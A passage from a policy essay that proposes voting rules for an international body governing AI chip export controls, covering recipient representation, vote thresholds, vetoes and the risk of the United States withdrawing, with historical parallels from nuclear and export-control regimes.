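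Malaysia would be in the same position whenever it voted on a rule that the United States wanted. A secret ballot would protect its government from reprisals, but it would also hide the vote from Malaysians. A guaranteed minimum supply of compute would help more, because Malaysia could then vote no without risking its hospitals' supply. The recipient states should also elect the four recipient members themselves, as the IAEA's regions in effect do, because suppliers could pick governments that already agreed with them.

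### Governments that don't speak for their people

The Emirati government could hold a seat without having to answer to voters. Reserving the recipient seats for democracies, whose consent counts for more on Buchanan and Keohane's standard, would exclude some of the biggest buyers of chips. The body would then govern those buyers without giving them a vote, which was the original complaint.

Even a democratic government represents its companies and citizens imperfectly. Malaysia's representative might trade away a data-centre operator's interests for a better customs deal. So even if Malaysia had a seat, the operator would still need reasons, a hearing and a review of its own case. The seat would give the Malaysian nurse a little more influence than she has now, because she can help vote out the government that holds it but can't remove anyone at BIS.

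### Vetoes on safety rules

Russia's conduct at Wassenaar shows the risk of requiring every member to agree. One government could block a rule against a real danger because it was angry about something else, or because its own companies profited from the trade. China would have reason to do this if it held one of the recipient seats, but Beijing would see a body without China as another CoCom.

A threshold of seven votes avoids most of the problem. China could not block a restriction unless two of the other three recipients agreed, but the suppliers would have to persuade two recipients to pass one. The body could also require fewer votes to start a restriction than to keep it. Five votes might be enough to stop shipments for 120 days, so that the suppliers could act in an emergency, while a longer restriction would need seven. The rules would have to prevent the suppliers from letting a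 restriction lapse and immediately adopting it again.

### Suppliers that leave

The United States could refuse to join, or leave after losing a vote and return to the foreign direct product rule. It is unlikely to join at present, since Trump, as quoted by VOA, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In 1946, by contrast, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it proposed an international authority to run dangerous nuclear work, with no veto to protect countries that broke the rules. But it meant to keep its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

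Other governments could give the United States a reason not to leave the joint body, using the kind of resistance Britain and France showed to its pipeline order in 1982. The Dutch and Japanese governments could promise to copy only those new controls that the body had approved. This would put less pressure on the United States than the resistance did in 1982, because it can apply its own rules to much of their equipment, but it still relies on the two governments for enforcement.

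Recipients can expect only limited power because suppliers can leave. At six votes, suppliers would lose very little power and recipients would gain very little. At eight, the United States might well prefer to act alone. It is more likely to accept seven for decisions that already depend on foreign help, such as how inspectors locate chips in Malaysian data centres or what customs officials must report, than for deciding whether China gets the H200.
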